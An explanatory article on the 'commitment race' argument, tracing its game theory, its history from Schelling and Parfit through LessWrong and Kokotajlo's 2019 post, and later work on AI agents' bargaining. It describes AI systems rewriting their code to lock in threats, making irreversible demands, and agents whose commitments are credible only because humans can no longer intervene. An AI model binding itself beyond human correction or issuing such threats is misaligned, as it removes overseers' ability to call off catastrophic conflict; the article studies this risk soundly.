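# The commitment race argument: why capable agents might bind themselves too early, with catastrophic results

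## The argument in outline and the game theory it needs

The commitment race argument concerns agents that can bind themselves in advance to a course of action. The agent that commits first often gains an advantage, because the others then have to work around its commitment. Agents that see this advantage will hurry to commit, and may do so before they understand their situation or know what the others have done. If two agents have made incompatible commitments, neither can back down, and both suffer the resulting conflict, perhaps along with everyone near them. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best-known statement of the argument in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He had future AI systems in mind, since a program that can rewrite itself can bind itself far more firmly than a person can.

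A commitment race differs from the race among companies and states to build advanced AI first. A laboratory wins that race by gaining a capability before its rivals do, whereas winning a commitment race means giving up the freedom to act differently later, in a way that others have to take as settled when they choose. Two equally capable AI systems that started running in the same hour could therefore be in a commitment race with each other. Even if a treaty ended all competition between laboratories, the systems its signatories later built could still race to commit.

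### Threats and commitments

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Its basic notion is the best response, the action that serves an agent best given what the others will do. When every agent's action is a best response to everyone else's, the actions form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing only its own action.

A threat is an announcement that one will harm someone unless they comply. Many threats are weak because the person making them would do better not to carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a man who wants to buy his neighbour's land cheaply and says he will build a sewage plant on his own plot next door unless she sells. The plant would damage him as well as her, so if she refuses, his best response is not to build it. She can work this out before she answers,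 so she can ignore the threat. But if he first signs a contract that obliges him to build if she refuses, she can no longer count on him to back down.

The contract is a commitment, meaning a change an agent makes to itself, its successor or its situation that fixes how it will act later, even if acting that way turns out to be against its interests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's telling, Cortés changed his situation by burning his ships on landing in Mexico and making sure the Aztecs saw him do it. His soldiers could no longer retreat, and the Aztecs knew it. An AI system can also deploy subagents that must follow instructions others can audit, an example from Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni also counts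 a change to an agent's own values or decision rule as a commitment.

Having fewer options can be an advantage. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of an early classic of game theory, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

For this to work, the other side has to know of the commitment and believe in it. According to the lecture notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, the commitment must be observable, since otherwise anyone could claim to have made one, and irreversible, since a commitment that the agent can take back leaves the game unchanged. A credible commitment is one that others have good reason to expect the agent to carry out.

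A prudent AI system could try to make its commitment less irreversible by adding an escape clause, under which it drops its demand if it verifies that another system has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that rivals who saw the clause could exploit it by making high demands of their own, so the system may reason that it does better to make its demand unconditional.

Commitments can be unconditional ("I will drive straight") or conditional on what others do ("I will build unless you sell"). One party can make some commitments alone, while others require several parties, as a legal contract does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws both distinctions and suggests that unconditional commitments by a single agent may be the easiest to make, because the agent needs only some way to shape its own incentives or options. In a commitment race, each party makes its commitments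 alone, without asking for the other side's consent.

### Chicken, and a division of 100 units

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each driver most prefers to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, swerving alone, and, worst by far, crashing. Each therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, there are two equilibria, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. The rules don't determine which one occurs, but a commitment can settle it. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view, the other can only swerve or crash, and so swerves.

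Bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units of something to divide. If neither commits, they split it 50/50. Either can instead commit in advance to a demand of 60, meaning that it will accept no less than 60. If A has committed to 60 and B learns of this before making a commitment, B takes the remaining 40. If both have committed to 60, their demands add up to 120, which is more than the 100 units available. Neither can back down, so they fight. The fight destroys the whole prize and 50 units of each agent's existing property, so each ends at minus 50. In the table, A's result is listed first in each cell.

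| | B stays free | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays free | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

This is a game of Chicken with payoffs of 60 for winning, 50 for the tie, 40 for giving way and minus 50 for the crash. Committing is the best response to an opponent who stays free, since 60 beats 50, but staying free is the best response to one who has already committed, since 40 beats minus 50. Compared with the even split, a successful commitment only transfers ten units from one agent to the other, whereas a crash leaves each of them 100 units worse off.

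An agent that can't see whether the other has committed may still want to take the risk of committing. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B is committing too. If A commits, its expected payoff is 60(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 60 − 110*p* units. If A stays free, its expected payoff is 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p* units. Committing therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is below one in ten.

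Suppose A thinks it 95 per cent likely that B will stay free. A then expects 54.5 units from committing and 49.5 from waiting, so A commits. B has the same opinion of A, makes the same calculation and commits too. Both end at minus 50 because each calculated correctly from a wrong belief about the other.

DiGiovanni describes nearly this case for AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each AI verifies the other's demand only some time after it is locked in, so both demands may be locked in before either AI has verified the other's.

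### The narrow sense of "consequentialist"

B's choice of 40 over minus 50 looks like plain good sense, but it depends on what kind of agent B is. In *The Commitment Races problem* Kokotajlo makes the argument about agents he calls consequentialists, and he uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers usually do. A consequentialist in his sense chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. It gives no weight to how its present options came about, not even to whether someone arranged them with malice. (On a looser definition everyone would qualify, because one can always list "obeying the moral law" among the consequences of an act. He admits that his own definition is still somewhat fuzzy.)

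When such an agent learns that A has committed to 60, it compares 40 with minus 50 and takes the 40, without considering whether A had any right to make the demand. An agent that cared about the history of the offer might consider this and refuse.

Kokotajlo describes narrow consequentialists as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten someone if they think the victim might give in and won't retaliate, and they predictably give in to credible threats themselves. But they also consider later consequences, so a narrow consequentialist will refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if it thinks that doing so would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks this concern for reputation is enough to make them resist in most ordinary circumstances, but he worries about cases where the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that it isn't.

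### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument goes in six steps.

1. Agents yield to commitments they know of, and exploit agents who yield. B settles for 40 once it knows of A's demand, and A, expecting this, makes the demand.
2. So the earlier commitment wins. "Earlier" refers to the order in which the agents learn of each other while they make up their minds, for which time by the clock is only a rough stand-in.
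3. So learning about others can cost an agent bargaining power. B gives way because it has found out about A's commitment. Had A expected B never to find out, A would have had nothing to gain by committing.
4. So agents commit earlier than is good for them jointly, while they understand less. Each has a reason to go on learning before it does anything drastic, but the wish to get in first pulls against it.
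5. Commitments made in ignorance of each other can be incompatible and irreversible. The agents are then in the bottom right corner of the table, with no way out.
6. The power to commit may arrive before the judgement to use it well. An AI system might be able to fix its future conduct by editing its code while it still knows little about bargaining.

The conclusion is that such commitments carry a risk of catastrophe, and that the risk is worth the effort of preventing.

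Kokotajlo himself finds something very silly in two supposedly rational agents racing to limit their own options before the other one limits them. But the silliness comes from the situation, because at each of the first four steps an agent does what serves it best, given how it expects the others to behave.

When the agents commit, they might be unaware of a possibility that matters. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post about keeping AI systems from making catastrophic commitments, gives the example of a system that has never conceived of its counterpart's attitude to fairness. Because the possibility is missing from its beliefs altogether, rather than judged unlikely, no amount of careful calculation with those beliefs would make the system hesitate. The fourth premise is a reason to doubt that even a capable system would fill such gaps before committing.

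The first four premises form a chain in which each depends on the one before. The fifth is a separate claim about what commitments can be like, and the sixth is about the order in which AI systems will acquire two abilities. Someone could accept the whole chain and still see little danger if hasty commitments were nearly always compatible or if the agents could undo them. It is also possible to accept the first five premises for agents in general but deny the sixth for advanced AI, on the view that any system able to bind itself so firmly would also know better than to do it in a hurry.

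### How strong the claim is

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that the stakes are high enough that people should think much more about prevention than they had so far. He says he is not claiming that disastrous commitments are the default outcome for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He labels the post's claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and near the end he says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

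Kokotajlo also thought the problem might be very big. He wrote that he would not be surprised if "solving bargaining" turned out to matter even more than value alignment, the task of giving AI systems the right values. In a note added in September 2020, he ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

These remarks are consistent if we separate how likely the disaster is from how bad it would be. An improbable outcome can still deserve a great deal of work if it would be terrible and the work would make it less likely. That is why the later premises need only "can" and "may". To answer the argument, a critic would have to show that the chance of disaster is negligible or that nothing done beforehand would reduce it. Showing that most AI systems would avoid the trap is not enough. A defender has to show that the disaster is more than a logical possibility, so the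 premises must hold for agents that someone might actually build.

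## How the argument arose in AI safety discussion

Most parts of the argument predate worries about AI. In the bargaining chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling discussed how negotiators can bind themselves. A union leader, for instance, can stir up the members until they would never forgive him for accepting less than he demanded. Schelling also saw the danger that a negotiator may get stuck in a position the other side can't meet, and the talks then break down. But his negotiators had to bind themselves through members, contracts and public pledges, which take time to arrange and are seldom completely binding. The philosopher Derek Parfit later imagined people who could bind themselves more directly.

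### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered people who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, and who are transparent, so that everyone can see how everyone else is disposed to act. Threats between such people are empty, as the threat to build a sewage plant was before the man signed his contract. By a threat Parfit meant saying "I shall do X unless you do Y" when doing X would be worse for both parties. (If it would be worse only for the other person, he called it a warning.)

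Suppose one of these people turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. The others see the change and believe his threats. He might use them only to deter attackers, but Parfit thought it would be tempting to go further. The threat-fulfiller could refuse to cooperate on anything unless he got the largest share, and the others would agree because refusing would leave them worse off. He could even enslave them. Parfit's remedy was for the others to become "threat-ignorers", who ignore threats even when they know that this will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller who can see that someone is a threat-ignorer has nothing to gain by threatening them.

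Parfit illustrated this with a story called My Slavery. Two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The only limit on his power is that he has to leave his slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the master wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. So the slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, which involves making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The master can see the change, and the slavery ends.

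Then, by bad luck for both, the master briefly forgets that the other man has changed. He wants a coconut that the former slave has just picked, and repeats his usual threat. The former slave knows that the master will carry it out but refuses anyway, and the master blows them both up.

Parfit held that the refusal was irrational. The slave had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, because he stood to escape a wretched life at a small risk. But it was still irrational to refuse a coconut when he knew that refusing meant death and would benefit no one. It was in his interests to acquire the belief that ignoring threats is rational, but that doesn't show the belief is true. Parfit said the same about keeping promises when it is against one's interests.

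The commitment race argument has more to do with a remark Parfit makes in passing than with this verdict, since the bomb goes off whether or not the refusal was rational. Parfit remarks that the master foolishly had not threatened to ignore any such change in his slave. If he had done so in time, becoming a threat-ignorer would have been far more dangerous for the slave. Each man therefore has a reason to fix his own disposition before the other does. Parfit needed a lapse of memory to bring about the explosion, because his islanders change one after the other and in full view. Agents who bind themselves before they learn of each other can reach the same outcome without such a lapse.

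A reader copied out Parfit's pages under Kokotajlo's post. The people Kokotajlo credited with describing the problem before him had come to it through designing decision theories for AI.

### Decision theory on LessWrong

Parfit accepted that someone could have good reason to make himself act irrationally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the forum LessWrong, wanted a decision theory under which a rational agent would have no reason to replace its own way of deciding. He had invented one, timeless decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational intelligences would have to betray each other in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In August 2009 he was discussing the theory on LessWrong with the programmer Wei Dai.

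Dai had found a case that seemed to count against timeless decision theory. In the example, someone has to submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a pool with two programs that run the theory and can read the new program's code. The person does better by submitting a program that always defects than by submitting one that also runs the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the case might lie outside the class of problems for which he had claimed the theory was consistent. He also listed "who acts first" in negotiations between such agents as an open problem.

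They then argued about what "first" could mean for programs that predict each other. Dai noticed that an agent with too little computing power to predict its opponent seemed to have the advantage, because the opponent could predict it and would have to take its choice as given. He asked why the theory produced "stupid winners". Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't convinced anyone had shown that it did. One of the intuitions behind his theory was that more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent. Still, he thought the subject was dangerous, compared it to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in Chicken, and said he didn't yet understand it well enough to try such tactics in real life.

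In 2009, people were already disputing whether learning about others can hurt an agent and whether agents have an incentive to think less before acting. But the scenarios they discussed were far from most people's idea of an AI risk. Yudkowsky and Dai were talking about programs that simulate one another and, at one point, the designers of AIs in distant parts of reality whose decisions might mirror each other.

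The exchange was then largely forgotten. When Kokotajlo wrote his post, he dated the problem to 2016 at the latest. Dai later found the old threads, which he called "mostly highly confused", and Kokotajlo changed the date to 2009. Dai thought one remark in the threads might offer a way out of the race to think as little as possible. The remark was that an agent that decides to think less in order to move first has to consider that opponents who reason as it does may decide the same. He also thought that having to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before it commits would be "a really hairy thing to have to do".

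By the late 2010s the discussion had moved to updatelessness. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best from some earlier state of belief and doesn't revise it when it learns more. Scott Garrabrant, who worked on the mathematical theory of agents, called one version, logical updatelessness, a central open problem in decision theory. An agent that knows all of logic and mathematics, and will only make new observations, can choose in advance what to do after each possible observation. But a real agent also keeps discovering the consequences of what it already knows. Its later self will be smarter than the self that chooses the policy, so the earlier self has to hand control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compared this to a human trying to direct a powerful AI.

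Abram Demski explored a partial answer in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent chooses its policy early, while it still knows little. This helps with a puzzle in which an agent does badly because it can simulate the predictor that is trying to predict it, learns the prediction, and treats it as fixed. An agent that chooses its policy before it can run the simulation avoids this. But an agent that doesn't know the prediction is probably ignorant of much else too, so someone has to decide how early it should choose.

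### Kokotajlo's post

Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, posted his version, *The Commitment Races problem*, in August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. The exact day is uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research catalogue dates the post to 1 August, but the earliest dated comment linking to it is from 23 August.

Kokotajlo presented the post as an attempt to generalise and articulate a problem that others had already been thinking about, and he illustrated it with stories from ordinary life. In one, he was playing a board game the week before when his friend Lukas said, roughly, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." Among the people he played with, this was normal and fun. He suspected that most people elsewhere would call it unsportsmanlike, perhaps outright bullying, and would think him a coward if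 he complied, which he didn't.

Another friend, as a toddler, used to threaten her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Kokotajlo asked his readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked and have it believed. He also wrote that when he first learned about updatelessness a few years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time. Both he and the toddler wanted to make commitments before they had the judgement to do it well, and they were safe only because they couldn't bind themselves.

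When a reader asked what would have gone wrong if he had succeeded, he had no clear example, only a nervous feeling. He thought that every version of updatelessness he knew of would probably have led him into disastrous behaviour. The problem had made him warier even of commitments that looked good, and he preferred to rely on the ones evolution had built into him, which had served his ancestors well.

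Earlier discussions limited the problem to agents that simulate each other or reason from a shared theory. *The Commitment Races problem* extended it to any narrow consequentialists who learn about each other while they are still making choices. It treated Chicken, extortion, the division of a pie and acausal bargaining as instances of the same problem. In acausal bargaining, agents that may have no contact reach a kind of bargain by predicting each other's reasoning. Kokotajlo considered this case particularly dangerous because the other parties are in effect observing an agent's thoughts, so the agent cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer. He wrote that becoming updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once.

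Kokotajlo still cited the acausal setting as one reason to expect AI systems to find credibility easy, and he concluded that the problem might be a big one "especially if acausal trade turns out to be a real thing". One commenter objected that raw power matters more than bargaining skill, because a threat can move a victim only as far as the threatener can hurt it. The commenter inferred that blackmail would matter mainly between agents of similar strength. Among superintelligences, that probably meant trade between universes, which the commenter doubted was real. Kokotajlo replied that agents might still commit too early for many other reasons. But he granted that on Earth one system might become so dominant, and credibility so hard to get, that this sort of game theory wouldn't matter much. In that case, he said, the acausal problem would still be a worry.

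That concession made the argument less persuasive to the many people who worry about AI but don't believe in acausal trade. Another commenter suggested a more practical reason for concern. The commenter had at first thought that theorists of rational agency had mostly solved the problem, but then realised that most people building AI don't use their theories. The commenter had also seen groups of people, some of them versed in those theories, lock themselves into punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

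About a year after the post, around the time he added his note on the problem's importance, Kokotajlo told a commenter that his estimate of its importance had only grown, but that he had made little intellectual progress on it. In February 2021 he led an online discussion, announced in *Meetup*, about how dire the problem was and how to solve it. Yudkowsky later objected that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a show of commitment. Dai was less confident, and doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone he knew of who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck at roughly the same place.

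### From acausal bargaining to agents that act for people

Organisations took up the post quickly. In December 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the charity behind what became the Center on Long-Term Risk, linked to it in its plans for the next year. The Center also linked to it in its 2021 survey of its work on multi-agent systems and its 2022 series on when AGIs would engage in conflict. Its researchers treated the race as one possible cause of conflict among several, so they could study it without first settling whether acausal trade was real. They also began to look for ways to make hasty commitments less dangerous. For example, a trainee mentored by the Center's Jesse Clifton described a protocol in which each commitment becomes binding only after a compulsory delay. After the delay, the agent can confirm or withdraw the commitment, depending on what the others have decided.

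Meanwhile, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* treated commitment largely as a remedy for conflict, in line with a standard explanation of war in political science, which is that states can't credibly promise to keep a bargain. The paper proposed research on algorithms that find the best action to commit to and predict how others will respond. Kokotajlo, by contrast, saw the danger in agents that can commit too well. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of commitment. An agent might prevent a war by promising not to attack, or start one by vowing to fight unless it gets 60 per cent of the prize. But an AI system that can make the first kind of commitment may well be able to make the second.

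*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, applied the idea of a commitment race to software that acts for ordinary users. It describes a possible "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants make and are able to carry out. A user whose assistant can bind itself sooner and more firmly than other people's assistants has an advantage over those people. In the report's example, Rita commits through her assistant, which narrows Robert's options. This may amount to coercion, unless Robert simply bypasses the assistants. How worrying it is depends on the context and on how much autonomy the assistants have, and it is more worrying if Rita and Robert have left the details of a budget to them.

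None of this requires agents to simulate each other or bargain with another universe. The report is also less pessimistic than Kokotajlo about commitment itself. A firm that uses AI to get its products to market first gains an advantage over its competitors, but society may benefit from the faster work. Assistants that can verify each other's commitments, for instance by reading each other's programs, might also cooperate where people could not.

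Lewis Hammond and colleagues then used Kokotajlo's term, and cited him, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. They argue that people and other agents have little reason by default to trust AI agents, which may be able to persuade, deceive and conceal what they do, and which deployers can easily create or delete. The natural remedy is to give the agents some way of committing themselves to cooperate. They point out that commitments can also turn out badly, and give the comic example of Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, which some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

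An AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human can't step in and undo it. Anyone who wants the benefit of the commitment therefore has a reason to delegate more to the agent. The problem gets worse if other parties can make incompatible commitments, which Hammond and colleagues describe as a commitment race. In their account, people give up the power to intervene because having it weakens their bargaining position, and they can then no longer call off a clash. This danger was not in Kokotajlo's post, where he pictured an AI that rewrites its own code.

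The argument is easier to believe about everyday agents in one respect, because companies can build assistants that negotiate for their users, whereas acausal trade may not exist. But an assistant that haggles over a budget will probably deal with the same parties again, under laws and with a reputation to protect, and Kokotajlo himself says these conditions make bullying less of a worry. His reasoning about agents that see each other's thoughts also doesn't apply to assistants, because they can bluff. So the race would still be disastrous only if the stakes were high and nobody could call off the commitments. The 2024 and 2025 reports give reasons to expect that such commitments could arise, but neither bases its argument on a recorded case of AI agents racing to make them.

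The disagreement has continued. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* appeared on LessWrong in April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In a later discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one participant proposed leaving the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AIs, but making sure that safeguards against failed bargaining are in place before it is too late. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda concerns one such safeguard, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

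## Why the first to commit gains, and when it does not

The "bully" and the "coward" of *The Commitment Races problem* are the same agent at different times. A narrow consequentialist acts as a coward when it gives in to commitments it has already learned of, and as a bully when it tries to influence what others have yet to decide. When it expects another agent to learn of its own commitment, it picks the commitment to which that agent's best response is the one it wants.

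The order of commitment can decide far more than ten units. In the division of 100 units, A demanded 60 only because the example allowed no other demand. B expects to end at minus 50 if they fight, so it will accept anything better than that. A could demand the whole prize plus 49 units of B's existing property, and B would still lose less by agreeing than by fighting. A's demand is limited by how badly a fight would hurt B. But if B has already made it known that it will fight if offered less than 50, A has to choose between an even split and minus 50, so it accepts the even split. Kokotajlo concludes that a would-be victim has as much reason to commit early as a would-be bully.

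A gains in this way only if B learns of the commitment, believes it, and then does whatever serves B best, and any of these conditions can fail.

### When the other side may not see clearly

Standard models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the second player sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the first mover loses the whole advantage if there is even a slight chance that the second player sees the wrong move.

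Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game much like Bagwell's example. A leader chooses left or right, and then a follower also chooses left or right. The table shows their earnings in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

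If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays right, which pays more whatever the follower does. The follower also plays right, and the leader gets 3.20 marks. But if the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader does better to play left. The follower then answers left, which pays 2.40 rather than 0.80, and the leader gets 4.80, a gain of 1.60 from being able to commit.

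Suppose the follower's report of the leader's move is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that the leader plays left, she will treat any report of "right" as an error and play left anyway. But then the leader can switch to right and collect 6.40, so her certainty was misplaced. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to play right, as they would if they moved at the same time.

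*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed, however, that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, its outcome is close to the one the leader would get with perfect observation. With the payoffs in the table and an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader plays left 99 times in 100. Because the leader occasionally plays right, a report of "right" is now as likely to be true as false, so the follower has a reason to heed it. She always plays left after a report of "left", and does so about 49 per cent of the time after a report of "right". The leader expects to earn about 4.78 marks, and still 4.60 if one report in ten is wrong.

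Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game for money, with 20 pairs each at error rates of zero, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Everyone played five rounds, each with a new partner. At 1 per cent, 13 of the 20 leaders played left in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10 per cent, the number rose from 7 to 14. Another 22 students played ten rounds at 10 per cent, and 9 of the 11 leaders were playing left at the end. Followers mostly believed the reports, and the leaders learned this. Bagwell's equilibrium matched how beginners played at the higher error rate fairly well but matched experienced players badly.

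By Bagwell's result, players who observe each other imperfectly and do not randomise have only the equilibria they would have if they moved at the same time. The students' game has one such equilibrium, which the leader dislikes, but the division of 100 units is a game of Chicken and has two, one favouring each side. So A can still win when B observes it imperfectly, but moving first no longer guarantees this. B might be so sure that A has not committed that it dismisses a correct report of A's commitment as a mistake and commits as well, which leads to a fight. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can verify each other's demands only after a delay, so neither has any report to go on when it commits.

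Having to pay to observe the leader's action can undermine the advantage of committing first as much as noise does. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of observation leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader who knows the follower won't check gains nothing by committing. But commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. The advantage can also survive noise in games with more than two players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, except in games with specially balanced payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation can still be approximately reached when there is a little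 noise.

Poor observation makes the gain from moving first less certain, but it can also cause the clash that both sides want to avoid, so it would be unwise to count on it to prevent a commitment race.

### Reputation, and why it may restrain AI systems less

Even when B sees and believes A's commitment, it may refuse to give way. A few of Huck and Müller's students refused, though they would never meet the same partner again. In the sessions without noise, about one in ten followers who saw the leader play left answered right, which cost both players money, and one follower did so four rounds in a row.

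People who expect to meet again have a further reason to refuse. Suppose B faces a demand for 60 and thinks giving in will invite more demands like it. Fighting now leaves B 90 units worse off than giving in, and giving in to each later demand would leave B ten units worse off than an even split. So fighting now is worthwhile if it will prevent more than nine later demands. If enough potential victims reason like this, bullies no longer gain from making such demands, and people rarely have to fight.

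Kokotajlo expected readers to object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so we might expect the same of AGI. He gave five reasons to doubt this argument, some much stronger than others.

He first points out that an AGI could make devastating commitments just by altering its code. For example, it could adopt a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single violation for ever. Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to revenge, couldn't make such a commitment at will and did so only because his father was murdered. The argument is a good one if the system controls its own code and nobody can restore the earlier version. One reader of the post replied that an agent that really could bind itself would be far more reluctant to do so than a person, because it would give up the chance to respond to things it can't foresee. But such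 an agent also has more to gain from going first, since others have more reason to take its commitment seriously.

Kokotajlo's second reason is that AGIs will find it easier to make their commitments credible. This doesn't follow from the first, because rewriting one's code doesn't show anyone else what the new code is. B would have to inspect A's code, check that A is running it, and rule out any other system that might undo the commitment. Another reader imagined an AI that throws away its steering wheel but has an accomplice waiting with a replacement. Commitments would be easier to make credible if each agent could follow the other's reasoning in full, as Kokotajlo supposes in the acausal case, but credibility remains a practical problem for ordinary AI systems.

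Some AGIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, which would let them risk less by making threats. But a system that is overwhelmingly stronger than its victim hardly needs to bargain, since it can take what it wants. And a system that its victim can't hurt doesn't risk mutual ruin by making demands. So being hard to punish after a threat matters most for commitment races when the system would still lose a great deal in an open fight.

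The fourth reason concerns reputation, which may matter less to an AGI than to a person. Kokotajlo argues that an AGI may face more devastating threats, and that it may not believe there are other powerful agents around who will bully it if it shows weakness. On the first ground, if a fight left B at minus 500 instead of minus 50, B would lose 540 units by refusing, and refusing would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 54 later demands of the same kind. Few agents could expect that many. The second ground applies to an AI that deals with only one rival of comparable power, because it has no audience to impress. But a commercial assistant that negotiates for thousands of users does have an audience, and if many copies of it are running, everyone can infer from one copy's behavior how the others will behave. So the fourth reason is strong for a few dominant systems and weak for the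 AI agents that companies sell.

Finally, Kokotajlo notes that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy, and that we should want AGI to do better than people, not just as well. The second point is about what standard to set, but the remark about anarchy gives a reason to expect AIs to behave worse than people, because it suggests that people owe some of their peace to governments as well as to reputation. Kokotajlo later gave the example of kidnapping, which is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. AI systems that no authority can police would lack this protection.

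Reputation can even help a bully. In repeated games, players can sustain a very wide range of arrangements, including lopsided ones, if each expects punishment for departing from them, a result known as the folk theorem. Kokotajlo cited it in his post. When a reader asked how it supported his case, he replied that it didn't prove anything, but explained why he cited it. If both players begin by assuming that the first will punish the second for any departure from the first player's preferred arrangement, the first player gets that arrangement. One way to bring this about is to make a credible commitment before the other player does.

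### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky objects that a sensible agent would not give in fully to an unfair demand, even in a single encounter where reputation doesn't matter. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Anyone who cared only about the outcome would accept one dollar rather than nothing, so a player who could credibly commit to demanding nine would get it.

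Yudkowsky proposes a different policy for the responder. Suppose she considers five dollars each to be fair. She always accepts a demand for five or less. If the other player demands a larger amount *d*, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*d*, so the demander can never get more than five dollars on average. The table uses exactly 5/*d*, so it slightly overstates the demander's average payoff for any demand above five.

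| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

When the other player demands six dollars, this policy gives the responder an expected $3.33, less than the four dollars she would get by accepting. But nobody who understands the policy has a reason to demand six. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help either, because her answer depends on the size of the demand, not on when the other player fixed it. If every agent behaved like this, the second premise of the commitment race argument would fail, since the earlier commitment would no longer win.

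Mikhail Samin argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that smart agents will probably avoid commitment races because of a policy from *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote. A reader proposed the simpler rule of accepting any offer with a probability equal to the share offered. That rule also makes an even split the best thing to propose, but it means accepting four dollars out of ten only 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent under Yudkowsky's policy. Samin points out that Yudkowsky's policy wastes less because it accepts unfair offers as often as possible without rewarding the person who makes them.

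In the division of 100 units, refusing starts a fight that leaves both agents at minus 50, so B needs to refuse less often. If B accepts a demand for 60 with probability *q*, A expects 60*q* − 50(1 − *q*) units. To make this less than the 50 A would get from an even split, B has to refuse slightly more than one time in eleven. If A makes the demand anyway, B expects about 32 units, compared with 40 from giving in. If a fight left each of them at minus 500, refusing 2 per cent of the time would be enough. But each refusal would still start a catastrophic war, so the policy is safe only if it deters nearly everyone from making the demand.

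Committing to 60 stops being profitable for A whether every opponent refuses one time in eleven or one opponent in eleven always refuses. A fairly small number of stubborn agents can therefore protect the others, provided A can't tell in advance who is stubborn. Kokotajlo has similarly argued that an agent has a strong incentive to commit to a hard demand if it is confident that the others are narrow consequentialists, but that this incentive reverses if many of them have defences against exploitation. He added that an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist.

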